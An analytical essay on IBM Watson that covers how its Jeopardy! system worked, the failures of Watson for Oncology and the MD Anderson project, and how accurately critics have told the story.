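# IBM Watson as a cautionary tale about AI hype

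## What Watson was and what its Jeopardy! win measured

Watson was a question-answering computer that IBM built to play the American TV quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In February 2011, it beat two of the show's greatest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. It still comes up in arguments about AI because IBM went on to market it as a breakthrough for medicine, then lost most of that business by 2022. Whether the story supports the lessons people draw from it depends partly on what the quiz win measured.

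In 2011, Watson was a single machine that played *Jeopardy!*, though IBM later used the name for many products. A *Jeopardy!* board holds 30 clues in six categories. The host reads a clue aloud, a light comes on, and the first of three contestants to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so a good contestant has to know when not to buzz. But on the hidden "Daily Doubles" and the closing "Final Jeopardy" clue, players bet some of their winnings and have to answer whether or not they are sure.

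### How DeepQA answered a clue

Watson used a software design that IBM called DeepQA. Its builders explained how it worked in *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), published a few months before the match. Looking answers up in a database would have handled fewer than 2 percent of clues. DeepQA instead generated many possible answers and then tried to work out which one had the best support.

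In the first stage, parsers worked out the clue's grammar, and other components looked for the word that gives the type of answer wanted. In a chess clue about "this maneuver", that word is "maneuver". The team found 2,500 different words of this kind in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common covered less than half the sample, so writing special rules for each type would not have helped much. About 12 percent of clues had no such word and often used just a pronoun like "it" or "this".

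Watson then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, because it had no internet connection during play. It took titles and names from the results as candidate answers, several hundred per clue. The goal was to miss nothing, because no later stage could recover an answer the search had missed. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of questions.

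A quick filter cut the candidate answers to roughly 100. For each one, the system searched again with the candidate added to the query, to collect passages that might support it. More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence. For example, a clue might describe a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and the search might return a passage reporting that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon about equally, but one that compares grammatical structure can separate them, because the clue describes the person pardoned, and in the passage that is Nixon. Other scorers checked dates, geography or the reliability of the source.

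Finally the system merged duplicates such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", combined the scores and ranked the remaining answers. A machine-learning model, trained on old questions with known answers, determined how much each score should count. The system then had a top answer and a confidence, which was the estimated probability that the answer was right. Watson buzzed if the confidence cleared a threshold. David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained in a talk covered in *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) that the threshold went up when Watson was ahead and down when it was behind.

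On a single processor, all this took two hours per clue. IBM spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds.

A large language model (LLM), the technology behind today's chatbots, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People can use the same model for many tasks without rebuilding it for each one. DeepQA instead combined a search engine with more than 100 separate techniques, and adapting it to a new kind of question required adding components and retraining the ranking.

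### Precision and the share of questions attempted

Since a Jeopardy! contestant can decline to answer, a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well a system will play. The team therefore tracked both the share of questions the system chose to attempt and its precision, meaning the share of those attempts that were right. Raising the confidence required for an attempt reduces the number of attempts and, if the confidence estimates are any good, raises precision. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary system that would get 40 percent of questions right if it attempted them all. With perfect confidence estimates, it could attempt only the half it was most confident about and get 80 percent of those right, but with worthless estimates its precision would stay at 40 percent however few it attempted.

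The figures for real *Jeopardy!* players show how much IBM had to improve. PIQUANT, IBM's existing question-answering system, did very badly on the show's clues even after four weeks of adaptation.

| Player | Share of clues | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT | 100% attempted | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% attempted | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% attempted | about 85% |
| Typical human winner | 40–50% won on the buzzer | 85–95% |
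| Ken Jennings, 2004 winning streak | 62% won on the buzzer | 92% |

A human winner's share counts only the clues on which that player beat two rivals to the buzzer, while Watson's comes from tests with no rivals. So Watson's 70 percent against Jennings's 62 percent doesn't mean that Watson could answer more clues.

### The 2011 match

Before going on television, Watson played practice games against former contestants. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) reports that it won 64 percent of 73 games against ordinary contestants. After improvements, it won 71 percent of 55 games against people who had reached the semi-finals or finals of the show's annual Tournament of Champions.

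The televised contest was two games, shown over three evenings, with the scores added together. After the first evening Watson and Rutter were tied at $5,000 and Jennings had $2,000, according to Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*. By the end of the second, Watson had $35,734, Rutter $10,400 and Jennings $4,800. The final totals were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Despite the margin, IBM's researchers acknowledged that the result might have come down to the last clue if Jennings had found one more Daily Double late in the second game. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned in advance that a handful of games could not give a statistically meaningful measure of how well the system answered questions. The practice games and the tests on thousands of clues are much better evidence of its ability than the broadcast.

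### Why Watson answered "Toronto"

Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game, when the Final Jeopardy category was "U.S. Cities". Contestants had to identify the city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway. Watson's answer was Toronto, followed by five question marks.

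Ferrucci's later explanations make it possible to trace the error through most of the pipeline. The analysis stage had little information about what kind of answer was needed, because the clue refers to the answer only as "its" and only the category title indicates that it is a city. The search stage found the correct answer, Chicago, among its candidates. The error occurred in scoring and ranking, which put Toronto first at 14 percent, followed by Chicago at 11 and Omaha at 10, as Gianchandani reported.

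The category didn't rule out Toronto because Ferrucci's team had found that category titles "only weakly suggest" the expected answer, as he wrote in a post-mortem quoted in eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*. The words "U.S. city" in the clue itself would have counted for more. He added that several American towns are called Toronto, and that the Canadian one has a team in baseball's American League. The team had tried strict filters, but one that required one of the twelve calendar months as the answer in categories about months blocked "Ramadan" for a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar. A former colleague of the researchers writes in The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* that Watson would have answered Chicago with category limits switched on, but got more clues right overall with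 them off.

A blogger pointed out in *Watson, come here, I want you* that IBM explained why Watson failed to exclude Toronto, but not why a city with airports known as Pearson and Island matched the clue in the first place.

The episode shows that DeepQA ranked answers by the total weight of evidence. Toronto's being in Canada could lower its score, but no single fact of that kind could rule it out. This was a sensible tradeoff for *Jeopardy!*, with its puns and misleading categories. Watson's confidence was also sensibly low. At 14 percent, it would have stayed silent on an ordinary clue, but Final Jeopardy requires a response. The mistake did little damage because Watson was far ahead with $36,681, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*, and had bet only $947.

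A harsher critic in The New Atlantis (2011) collected over a dozen oddities from the broadcasts. In one, Watson answered "Picasso" when the correct response was an art period. The critic concluded that Watson was essentially a search engine with some basic language processing, which I think is too dismissive.

The team's own baseline tests count against it. A system that relied on plain text search could not distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, so it had no basis for deciding when to buzz. The critic had a stronger case about the type errors. DeepQA treated the type of answer a clue asked for as just one more score, which other evidence could outweigh.

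### The buzzer and the betting

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) objected to the buzzers because computers were already known to react faster than people. The day after the final broadcast, he wrote that Watson would still have done amazingly well if the players had taken turns, but that the contest would have been much closer.

IBM had already published its answer in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* (Gondek, 2010), which explained that Watson received each clue as text when it appeared on the board, and an electronic signal when the buzzer light came on. Watson then had to press a real button with a mechanical thumb. The best human players don't wait for the light. They listen to the host and time their press to coincide with it, which Watson could not do, so a human could sometimes buzz first.

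Human players can anticipate the signal to buzz, but pressing too early locks them out for a fraction of a second. Watson ran no such risk, and when its confidence was high it could press within about 10 milliseconds of the signal. IBM's researchers acknowledged to Markoff that the "buzzer factor" had helped, and in one round Watson won the buzzer on 24 of 30 clues. Using their own model, Tesauro and colleagues at IBM estimated that Watson would win about 70 percent of contested buzzes against two of the very best players, compared with a third each for three equally fast players.

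The same model gives a rough idea of what would have happened without a race to buzz in. Using records of the ten best players, the IBM team estimated that such a contestant tries to buzz on 85.5 percent of clues, with a precision of 91.5 percent. That is about 78 correct answers per hundred clues, compared with about 60 from Watson's 2010 figures. The comparison is crude, since Watson kept improving before the match and could have attempted more clues at lower precision. Still, it supports Aaronson's guess that the contest would have been closer.

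Watson's success also depended on game strategy. In simulations, it won 50 percent of games when it used simple rules for betting, choosing clues and late-game buzzing, and 70 percent when it used the strategies IBM had optimised for those decisions, with no change in how well it answered questions.

### How far the result carried over

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing AI systems with each other or with people. *Jeopardy!* was a demanding one, with its wide range of subjects, convoluted language and penalties for misplaced confidence. External validity is a separate matter: it means how far performance on a test carries over to other tasks and settings. (To go further and treat a quiz win as progress toward general intelligence is to commit what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy.)

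Aaronson reported in a comment under his post that people around MIT doubted Watson was really a general-purpose system and suspected it was a highly optimised *Jeopardy!* machine. Ferrucci and colleagues had some evidence on this from the question-answering test of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), whose questions are also factual but much more simply worded. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, were both designed for TREC, and both scored below 15 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2008 the team tested DeepQA, by then above 50 percent on *Jeopardy!*, on TREC questions. It scored about 35 percent without adaptation, and over 60 percent after the team added components from the two older systems and retrained the ranking on TREC questions. When the team repeated the test in 2010, accuracy rose from 51 percent before adaptation to 67 percent after it.

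Watson's design transferred to another task and beat systems built for it, but that task also consisted of short factual questions, and the retraining depended on a supply of questions with agreed answers.

A *Jeopardy!* clue comes in a familiar format and has a correct response that the show's writers settled in advance, while plenty of real work offers neither. IBM and the producers also excluded clues that used pictures or sound or needed spoken instructions. Contestants never have to advise someone when good sources conflict, or notice that a crucial fact is missing and find it. Ferrucci told Markoff that the real goal was a dialogue with follow-up questions, like the computer on *Star Trek*, which the quiz didn't allow. In Newswise's *What We Learned from Watson's Toronto Answer on Jeopardy*, Cornell sociologist Trevor Pinch drew a similar contrast between answering clues of around 25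 words and helping a distraught passenger whose problem may have no unique answer. Watson only lost points for a wrong response on the show, but IBM planned to announce a version for doctors the day after the last broadcast.

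## What IBM promised and what hospitals and schools found

After the quiz show, IBM took the Watson name into medicine and then education, and much of the press expected a revolution. Science-Based Medicine later recalled headlines such as "The future of health care could be elementary with Watson." Two separate cancer projects followed. The Oncology Expert Advisor was a custom system for MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, and doctors there never used it to treat patients. Watson for Oncology was a commercial product that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold to hospitals around the world. The two projects ran into different problems, so we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

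### The Oncology Expert Advisor

MD Anderson and IBM began working together in 2012 and announced the Oncology Expert Advisor in October 2013. ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) says the system was supposed to analyze the records of patients with leukemia or lung cancer, advise their doctors and match them with clinical trials. The hospital shelved it in late 2016. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* adds that nobody had adapted it to the hospital's newer record system, so it could not work with current patient data.

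By then the project had cost $62.1 million, according to an audit by the University of Texas System, MD Anderson's parent body. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* gives the audit's title as *Special Review of Procurement Procedures*. The auditors examined how the hospital bought services and managed contracts, and found that it had not followed established policies, as reported in Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) likewise reported that MD Anderson had skirted the university's purchasing rules. The auditors gave no opinion on whether the technology worked, so their report is good evidence that the hospital spent a lot of money badly, but it doesn't show why the system never reached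 the clinic.

The main source for that is Lynda Chin, the doctor who led the project. She spoke to the health news site STAT for a 2017 investigation, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team's first big problem was getting Watson to read medical records, which are full of acronyms, shorthand, mistakes and different writing styles. The team also had to work out how to test such a system for safety and fit it into a hospital's daily work.

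Chin called the shortage of data a showstopper. To improve on existing care, Watson would have needed to find subgroups of patients who respond differently to a treatment. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients are not many for that purpose, and no network of hospitals was pooling its records.

Chin had reason to stress the technical difficulties because the audit had flagged violations of purchasing rules under her leadership. Still, her account of the records is plausible, since doctors' notes are nothing like the short, tidy clues of *Jeopardy!*.

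### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology avoided much of the difficulty of reading medical records because hospital staff could type in the details. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patient data, then clicked "Ask Watson". The system sorted possible treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (orange) and "not recommended" (red).

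Cancer cases don't come with known answers as old *Jeopardy!* clues do, so doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had to supply them. STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors and five IBM engineers work through bladder cancer, including what to recommend when the cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. Another option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation specialist pointed out that not every decision had a trial to support it, but the doctors still had to choose a color rating.

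Watson's advice reflected what doctors at one hospital preferred, and the system did not learn from whether earlier patients had lived or died. It searched medical journals only for studies to display beside a recommendation it had already made, and those studies did not always support the recommendation. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, said that Watson sometimes suggested a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The study it displayed as evidence was about patients whose cancer had spread there.

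The New York doctors openly acknowledged their influence. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called it "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience is the next best thing when no trial exists. That is a reasonable argument for giving a specialist's opinion to a doctor who rarely sees a particular cancer, but it is much weaker for specialists in Copenhagen or Seoul, who have experience of their own.

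STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, had presented to colleagues in June and July 2017. According to the slides, only one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, or invented patients. There were 635 such cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and IBM chose these numbers without advice from statisticians.

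Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that early training in 2014 had used real past cases, but that IBM found invented ones more suitable. Real cases show how doctors treated people years ago, and standards of care change quickly. Some outside experts agreed that invented patients could work if they resembled real ones, though one wanted to see that checked.

IBM's public statements gave a different impression, as these examples from the two STAT investigations show:

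| Date | IBM's claim | What STAT found |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | The product compares patients with "thousands of historical cases" (IBM website) | By July 2017, training used between 106 and 635 invented cases for each of eight cancers |
| June 2017 | Doctors would revolt if IBM took it away (Deborah DiSanzo, head of Watson Health) | A doctor at the Jupiter hospital told IBM they couldn't use it for most cases |
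| 2017 | The sheer amount of data removes any bias (DiSanzo) | Recommendations came from the New York doctors' preferences |
| Spring 2018 | Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data, including past patients and their results (John Kelly, senior vice president) | The training did not use patients' outcomes |

IBM later said that DiSanzo's remark about bias referred to Watson in general. Some customers had misunderstood how the system worked. The head of a New Jersey hospital group, for example, told STAT that it drew on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best.

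### What "unsafe and incorrect" referred to

The phrase in STAT's headline comes from Norden's slides, which said that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example detailed in the slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy plus bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warns that it can cause fatal hemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

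Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this recommendation came up in system testing and did not concern a real patient. STAT found no mention in the documents of any patient being harmed. A doctor also had to approve any treatment, and an oncologist would probably know about the bleeding risk. The product could still have hurt someone, since the documents did not come from a search for injuries. But they do show that IBM promoted the product while knowing it had given dangerous advice.

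They also show that Norden said different things in public and in private. In an interview for the 2017 investigation, he dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson, noting that nobody had run a randomized trial of parachutes. But in his June 2017 slides, he warned that a rigorous study at that stage "could be embarrassing at best" and might seriously damage the business. He also wrote that the design of the existing studies, which measured Watson's agreement with doctors, made negative findings unlikely.

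IBM responded that it had improved the software through 11 releases in the past year. By then, 230 hospitals were using it.

### How often Watson agreed with doctors

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice agreed with that of a panel of doctors. One of the highest figures came from a hospital in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) reported that Watson agreed with the hospital's tumor board, a group of specialists who discuss cases together, in 93 percent of 638 breast cancer cases. Four of the eleven authors, including Norden, were current or retired IBM employees.

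The health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera criticized the study in *Journal Review* soon after it appeared (Coiera, 2018). He explains that the researchers compared the board's recommendations with Watson's twice. The first comparison found 73 percent agreement. However, the board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, while Watson gave its advice in 2016, and standards of care might have changed in the meantime. The researchers therefore sent the cases of disagreement back to the board for a fresh decision, which raised agreement to 93 percent.

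It was sensible to let the board update its old decisions, but the board should have reconsidered all 638. As Coiera points out, it might have changed its mind about some of the cases where it had originally agreed with Watson. Because the board didn't revisit those cases, the second round could not lower the score.

The study also counted a case as agreement if the board's choice appeared anywhere on Watson's "for consideration" list, and the paper doesn't give the length of those lists. In the first comparison, Watson "recommended" the board's choice in only 46 percent of cases. Two trained cancer doctors had also read the records and entered the data by hand, so people had already done some of the hard work.

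Agreement with doctors was often lower elsewhere. A Danish hospital dropped Watson after finding about 33 percent agreement in an unpublished test. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung et al., 2019) covered 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer in South Korea. Watson recommended the treatment their doctors chose for 41.5 percent of them, and listed it as either recommended or "for consideration" for 87.7 percent. In half of the 38 cases where Watson did not recommend the doctors' choice, the doctors had chosen S-1, a drug that Korean hospitals use routinely after stomach surgery and American hospitals do not.

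Watson's omission of a treatment containing S-1 also lowered its agreement with doctors in China. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found 54.5 percent agreement for 235 stomach cancer patients, even on the generous count. The figure would have been 77.9 percent if Watson had listed one standard Chinese combination that includes S-1.

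*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies, none of them randomized. It reported agreement in 1,473 of 1,807 cases, or 81.5 percent, though its subtotals by cancer stage add up to 1,522, or 84 percent. When only "recommended" treatments were counted, for which more data were available, agreement fell to 1,299 of 2,463 cases, or 52.7 percent. Over a third of the cases behind the 81.5 percent figure came from the Indian study, which counted agreement after the board's second review.

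| Study | Cancer | Patients | "Recommended" only | Including "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somashekhar and colleagues, first comparison | Breast | 638 | 46% | 73% |
| Somashekhar and colleagues, after second review | Breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Choi and colleagues | Stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Tian and colleagues | Stomach | 235 | 43.0% | 54.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, pooled | Several | 2,463 and 1,807 | 52.7% | 81.5% |

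A broader review by Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, covers 26 Watson studies. Agreement between Watson and doctors ranged from 23.2 percent for breast cancer in a Korean study to 95.8 percent for ovarian cancer in a Chinese one. The review also describes a Korean study in which agreement on advanced colorectal cancer was 64.2 percent until the national insurance system began to pay for a newer class of drugs. Doctors switched to those drugs, but Watson kept ranking the older ones first, and agreement fell to 20.3 percent.

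### Why agreement doesn't show whose advice was better

Suppose that Watson and a panel of doctors each recommend a treatment for 100 patients and agree on 80 of them. Concordance is 80 percent whether Watson or the doctors made the better choice for the other 20, so the score doesn't show whether following Watson would make those patients' care better or worse. Watson and the doctors may also both be wrong about some of the 80. A system that only copied the doctors would score 100 percent and never improve on their choices.

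*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) reports an IBM-funded study by a team at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. The team paired the treatment each patient had received with one that Watson recommended. The two were identical in 166 of the 313 pairs. To find out whether Watson or the doctors were right in the rest, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged the treatments without knowing which came from Watson.

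The panel found only Watson's option unacceptable in 47 pairs, only the doctors' in 19, and both in 28. In total, it found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 pairs (24 percent) and the doctors' in 47 (15 percent). When the panel found both options acceptable but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times.

Watson did worse overall, but in a fair number of cases it had the better suggestion. The test favored the doctors because "acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practices, but the researchers also helped Watson by leaving out cases where its suggestions weren't available in Thailand. The panel didn't review cases where Watson and the doctors made the same suggestion, so it didn't count any mistakes they shared there.

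Some doctors changed their decisions after seeing Watson's advice. Wu and colleagues describe an American study of 88 breast cancer cases in which breast cancer experts agreed with Watson 80.8 percent of the time, whether or not they had seen its advice. Among doctors new to breast cancer, agreement rose from 62.5 to 87.9 percent after they saw it. Watson could clearly persuade less experienced doctors, which is useful if its advice is better than their own judgment but dangerous if it isn't. At a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly every time, according to a manager whose company owned most of the hospital. Watson had the most to offer in a place like this, but nobody there was in a good position to notice its mistakes.

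A few studies looked at survival. Tian and colleagues found that patients lived an average of 30.0 months when their treatment matched Watson's advice and 16.4 months when it didn't. Watson's advice played no part in their care, because the researchers entered the cases into the system afterwards. Patients who received a standard treatment may have lived longer because their illnesses were more straightforward than those of patients whose doctors chose something unusual. The researchers adjusted for cancer stage and a few other factors, but they couldn't adjust for everything that led a doctor to depart from the usual treatment.

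All 26 studies in the review by Wu and colleagues were retrospective or observational. None randomly assigned patients to treatment with or without Watson's help, so they cannot establish whether using it helped patients live longer or suffer less.

### The tutoring project

IBM also tried to turn Watson into a tutor, working with partners including the publisher Pearson. Satya Nitta, who led the effort at IBM's research center, told the education news site The 74 in 2024 that after about five years his team had concluded Watson couldn't do the job. It was good at answering questions, but a student who is struggling or bored often doesn't ask any. In Nitta's view, the team had overlooked that a tutor has to make a student want to keep going.

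This is one insider's explanation, given years later, and Nitta went on to co-found a company that makes AI assistants for teachers. It helps explain why the team gave up, but it doesn't measure how much students learned with Watson compared with other ways of teaching, and it can't show that a differently designed machine tutor would fail for the same reason.

### The end of Watson Health

IBM had already discontinued Watson for Oncology when it agreed in January 2022 to sell much of Watson Health to the private equity firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative. IBM sold mainly health data and analytics products that had little to do with the machine that played *Jeopardy!* or with advice on cancer treatment. Some of the main products came from Truven, a data company IBM bought for $2.6 billion in 2016.

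The sale shows that IBM no longer wanted a business it had once expected to compete for a $200 billion market. It is weaker evidence about the quality of Watson's medical advice, since companies also drop products that work but cost too much to sell and maintain. Watson for Oncology was expensive to connect to hospital records, and doctors had to keep retraining it as treatments changed. IBM withdrew it without ever running a trial to test whether patients did better with it.

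## How critics use the Watson story and how accurately they tell it

By the time IBM sold Watson Health, writers on AI had been using Watson as a warning for about five years. Some of their lessons fit what happened in the hospitals, but others depend on details they got wrong.

### How the example spread

In 2011 most doubts concerned the quiz itself, such as Aaronson's complaint about the buzzer. Later, while IBM was still building a leukemia adviser, DBMS2's *The games of Watson* compared the adviser to MYCIN, a medical AI program from the early 1970s. It also criticized IBM for habitually bundling dissimilar things and calling them a seamless whole. Few journalists were as wary, and Science-Based Medicine later described the coverage of Watson's move into cancer care as "overwhelmingly positive", with little attention to whether Watson could help patients.

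The tone changed in 2017, when the press reported the audit of MD Anderson's project. In June, Darrow wrote in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (2017) that Watson had produced plenty of promises and headlines, but that its profits and new business were unclear. STAT published its first investigation in September, and a medical blogger responded in *IBM Watson* (Respectful Insolence, 2017) that IBM's "hubris and hype have crashed into reality".

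Some critics also blamed reporters. Mind Matters quoted a Health News Review article by Mary Chris Jaklevic. According to its headline, the MD Anderson project had failed "and so did the journalism related to it". IBM had offered Watson as a way for doctors to keep up with thousands of new studies, but in the quoted passage Jaklevic argued that oncologists have too little good information. They often have to choose between drugs that no randomized trial has compared directly, and software that reads journals faster can't supply the missing evidence.

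Two later articles gave the story its standard form. Eliza Strickland's 2019 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum said in its title that IBM had "overpromised and underdelivered" on health care. ArnoldIT's *IEEE Spectrum Embraces Business Analysis* (2019) called Strickland's article reasonably balanced and described its subject as "digital snake oil". In 2021 Steve Lohr of The New York Times looked back at the decade since the quiz. According to the summary in Slashdot's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, Lohr reported that Watson's star scientist had to convince IBM that the machine wasn't a magic answer box, because his team had built it to predict correct answers in a trivia game. In an Aventine podcast, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the story "a tale of hubris" and a reason to distrust corporate hype.

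Researchers were still citing Watson in 2026. The bibliography of *GraphFlow* (2026), a paper on software for automating work with AI agents, opens with Charlie Schmidt's 2017 article on MD Anderson in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, followed by Strickland's article and a 2022 paper on AI products that don't work. Several other papers also rely on Schmidt or Strickland. There are therefore fewer independent investigations of Watson than papers that mention it, and a mistake in one account can easily pass into the next.

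### The first-step fallacy

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell asks why AI keeps going through cycles of confident predictions and disappointment. She blames four common assumptions and uses Watson to illustrate two of them.

The first-step fallacy, a term Dreyfus took from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, is the belief that a continuous path leads from today's programs to general intelligence, so that any improvement, however small, counts as progress toward it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Dreyfus thought the obstacle people kept failing to expect was common sense. Mitchell's examples of the fallacy include IBM's description of Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems, a new era of computing".

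That sentence is an awkward example because "cognitive computing" was IBM's own name for what it sold, as Darrow noted, and a first step into a new kind of product isn't obviously a claim about general intelligence. IBM's narrower and more damaging assumption was that a machine able to answer quiz clues was well on its way to advising on cancer. The record supports Mitchell on this point, because cancer cases lacked the agreed answers that quiz clues have.

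Watson's record is much weaker evidence that success on narrow tasks never leads toward general intelligence. Watson for Oncology took its ratings from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, so its problems are little evidence of how far the question-answering design could have developed. IBM could also have been right that the quiz machine was an advance but underestimated how much work remained.

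### "Reads" and "understands"

Mitchell also uses Watson to illustrate wishful mnemonics, a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott introduced in 1976 for labels such as "UNDERSTAND" that lead programmers to assume part of a program understands. McDermott suggested renaming that part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood. Mitchell applies the term to an IBM executive's claim that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and to a statement on IBM's website that Watson "understands context and nuance in seven languages".

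McDermott's test works well on Watson for Oncology. Without the word "read", IBM would have had to say that the software looked up studies to display beside a rating that doctors had already taught it. A customer who heard that would not have concluded that the advice came from the world's medical literature. At MD Anderson, the first big problem for Chin's team was getting Watson to read patients' records.

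Mitchell considers the defense that such words are only shorthand, since IBM's scientists knew that Watson didn't read as people do. She replies that the shorthand can still mislead the public and reporters, and can even affect how experts think about their own systems. Hospital executives did misunderstand where Watson's advice came from, which fits her reply. But IBM also made specific misleading claims, such as that Watson compared patients with thousands of past cases. Those claims could have misled buyers even if IBM had never used the word "understands", so the case can't show how much harm the vocabulary did by itself.

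### Impossible tasks and misleading sales

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, object that debates about AI ethics tend to assume the products work. They went through a public database of more than 800 AI controversies and kept 283 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They sorted the ways AI products fail into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. Watson appears under impossible tasks and failures of communication.

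A task is "practically impossible", in their terms, when nobody could do it properly with the data available. Their main example is software that predicts crime. It would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, but police records depend on which crimes victims report and where officers patrol, so better programming wouldn't help. A task can also be impossible for one developer and feasible for another with better data.

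"Misrepresented capabilities" are cases where a company sells a product for a purpose it knows the product can't reliably serve, even though the product may do something else useful. Raji and colleagues write that Watson may have been fully capable of some specific helpful tasks while IBM sold it as a remedy for health care in general. Putting Watson under both headings is consistent, because a company can attempt something its data can't support and then exaggerate the result.

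Good evidence supports the charge that IBM misrepresented Watson for Oncology, at least from mid-2017. By then IBM's own slides recorded unsafe recommendations, while its executives kept praising the product in public. It is harder to show what the people making the promises knew in earlier years, though Lohr's account of the scientist's warnings suggests that some of them had reason to be careful.

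The charge of impossibility fits the MD Anderson project better than Watson for Oncology. At MD Anderson, Watson struggled to extract treatment timelines from doctors' fragmented notes, and Chin herself called the shortage of data a showstopper. But Raji and colleagues also base the charge on the invented patients used to train Watson for Oncology, which they blame for its unsafe advice. Memorial Sloan Kettering had real cases, so using invented ones was a choice, possibly a bad one. Raji and colleagues classify an Idaho benefits formula, which officials built on faulty records, as an implementation failure because its developers chose a bad dataset. By that standard, Watson for Oncology should also be classed as an engineering failure.

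### Watson as a failure of oversight

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) test a well-known 2016 list of AI safety problems against real cases. They use Watson to illustrate scalable oversight, the problem that arises when checking whether a system is doing what people want is too expensive to do often. They argue that health care developers then fall back on a substitute goal or simulated data, which can leave out things that matter to patients.

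Measuring whether patients live longer takes years, so IBM trained Watson for Oncology on doctors' preferences, and its researchers mostly tested how often the software agreed with doctors. Raji and Dobbe instead describe MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor, and several of their details are inaccurate.

Raji and Dobbe cite the University of Texas audit as finding that the tool fell short of medicine's "gold standard". But the auditors examined purchasing and "reserved judgment" on Watson's intelligence, according to a July 2017 article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2017). Raji and Dobbe also write that privacy laws kept Watson from seeing patient records. But Chin's team had tried hard to get Watson to read them, and Raji's own 2022 paper describes IBM's work on the hospital's leukemia records.

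Raji and Dobbe also get the order of events wrong. They describe a cancer drug approved in 2018 on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. They say doctors changed their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases would not have been enough to change Watson's advice. "As a result", they write, the program shut down without doctors using it on patients. But MD Anderson had shelved the project in 2016, and the source Raji and Dobbe cite for the shutdown dates from 2017. Their worry that Watson would be slow to adopt new treatments is still reasonable, but the Korean colorectal cancer study is better evidence for it. In that study, Watson kept recommending older drugs after doctors had switched.

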